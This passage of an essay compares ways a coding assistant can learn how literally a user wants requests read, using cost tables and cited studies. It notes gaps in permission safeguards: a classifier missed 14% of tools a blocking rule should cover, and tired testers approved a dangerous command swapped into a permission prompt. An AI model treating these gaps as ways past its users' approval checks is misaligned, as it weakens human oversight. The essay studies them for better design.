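When the assistant infers the preference from each request, the user doesn't have to do anything, but a wrong guess is hard to correct. Ruth can turn off a mode she turned on, but if the assistant guessed, she can only fix this result and hope that it draws the right lesson from the correction next time. She also can't look up the rule behind the guess. Anthropic does not publish Claude Code's system prompt, and nilenso suspects that OpenAI has moved much of Codex's behavior out of the prompt and into the model's training, which users can't read or edit.

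A model may also interpret the same request differently on different days. In a separate part of the project, Yan built a program that uses a language model to sort an agent's tools by what they do, such as deleting or spending. It sorted ten clear tools and ten difficult ones ten times each. The clear tools got the same labels every time, but five of the difficult ones did not. When Yan simulated a rule that an agent must never take one kind of action, the program failed to stop 14% of the tools the rule should have covered. Sending uncertain cases to the user reduced that to 11%, but unnecessary prompts rose from 4% to 7%. Yan deliberately included many ambiguous tools in the test set. Labelling tools also isn't the same as interpreting requests, though "tidy up this function" is probably a difficult case too.

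Asking the user avoids guessing but uses up their attention. Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks and, partway through, replaced one permission prompt with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers weren't working on their own projects, and Anthropic published the result in support of its new default, but the decline within a session is what one would expect if the testers were getting tired.

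People seem to think harder about some questions than others. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it presents but only 3% of its permission requests. Plans are presumably wrong more often than routine commands, so attention doesn't explain the whole gap. Still, the gap suggests that people would consider a question about what they want ("Should I split the function as well?") more carefully than a question about whether a command may run.

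Under the break-even rule, a question is also worth asking when the chance of a mistake times the effort of repairing it exceeds the effort the question takes. Zhou and colleagues illustrate this with a five-step job in which the first two steps each succeed 70% of the time and the others 85% to 90%. Once the first step has been confirmed, the schedule that takes the least effort checks after the second, third and fifth steps.

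The next table applies the rule to each place the preference can be set, using invented numbers. It assumes that the account-wide value is wrong on 20% of tasks, a repair takes 180 seconds, choosing a mode or writing an override takes 5 seconds, and a question takes 10 seconds.

| What the user relies on | Further assumption | Average cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| account-wide value | none | 36 seconds |
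| a question before every task | half the answers are careless and leave the account-wide value in place | 28 seconds |
| a mode chosen for each task | she forgets 30% of the switches and has the wrong mode on 2% of other tasks | 19 seconds |
| inference from each request | it is wrong on 10% of tasks | 18 seconds |
| an override in the request | she remembers it in 70% of the cases that need one | 12 seconds |
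| a question before every task | every answer is careful | 10 seconds |

Small changes would reorder the list. Inference beats the mode only while it is wrong on fewer than about 10% of tasks. The assistants in the benchmark by Kim and colleagues were wrong far more often, though on deliberately difficult histories. The override appears to take little effort because the table leaves out the work of deciding whether to write one.

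### A mixed scheme, and the objections to it

A designer can combine most of these places. The assistant starts from the shared default for the kind of task plus the user effect, then moves towards the person's own average on that kind of task by the shrinkage weight w:

latitude = task default + user effect + w × (own average on the task − task default − user effect).

Suppose the default for editing documentation is 3 and Ana is half a point more literal than most people, so the assistant starts at 2.5. She then makes four documentation requests on which she wants 4 on average. With O / P = 4, as in the earlier example, w is one half and the value becomes 3.25. Anything a person writes in a request overrides the value for that request, so if Ana writes "only fix the typos", the assistant reads that request literally.

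Three papers describe parts of this, but none tests the full combination. Zhou and colleagues suggest treating each person's checking time as an adjustment to the population average and refining it as data arrive, but they leave this for future work. Yan suggests that an assistant could look for patterns in repeated answers and propose a narrower rule for the user to confirm. For example, if someone keeps approving messages to one recipient, the assistant could propose sending those without asking while still asking about messages to new recipients. The system that Xuan and colleagues tested combines a shared default with a personal adjustment, but has no adjustment for a person on a particular kind of task.

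Existing products give a single answer much more weight than the formula would. When a developer clicks "don't ask again", Claude Code turns that one answer into a lasting rule. With the numbers used for Ana, the formula would give it a weight of one fifth. Making a lasting rule is reasonable if the developer has thought about it, and less so if she only wanted the prompt to go away.

One objection to the mixed scheme is that people couldn't tell which layer to change. Simpler layers already have this problem. Claude Code's status command lists the settings files it has loaded but, as Anthropic acknowledges, doesn't show which file supplied each value. Those values do come from files, whereas Ana's 3.25 is calculated from everybody's data, her own record on all tasks and her record on documentation, so she has no single entry to correct. The assistant could instead show her a sentence ("I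 usually rephrase your documentation but don't restructure it") and let her edit that. Her edit would have to override the formula, or the formula would gradually undo it.

Values stored as a distance from a shared default also move when the default moves. By contrast, when Anthropic made auto mode the default in August 2026, anyone who had pinned a different mode kept it. Under the mixed scheme, if a company raised the default for documentation edits to 4 to make them freer for everyone, Ana's starting point would rise to 3.5. Her value after counting her own record would rise from 3.25 to 3.75, although nothing about her had changed. A designer could avoid this by freezing a person's values at the old default, but then the people with the longest histories would never benefit from a better default.

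The scheme also depends on sorting requests into kinds of task, and a wrong label can cause over-application as easily as a missing one. A request to "clean up the release notes" might count as documentation or marketing, and Ana may want quite different things in the two cases. Yan's participants were often inconsistent within a single category, so more categories would help in principle, but each would then have less data.

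The extra layers of settings may add little. Among the developers, shared task defaults added almost nothing to a per-user setting, and the surveys can't show how much an adjustment for each user-task pair would add. The defaults added much more for drivers, so a company would need its own repeated measurements to tell which layers are worth building.

It is also unclear what the assistant should learn from an override. If "only fix the typos" counts as evidence about Ana, a few rushed afternoons will make the assistant too literal with her documentation. If it doesn't count, the assistant ignores her clearest statements about what she wants. Counting all the overrides from one day as a single observation would limit the effect of one rushed afternoon, but the assistant would also adapt more slowly when Ana has really changed her mind.
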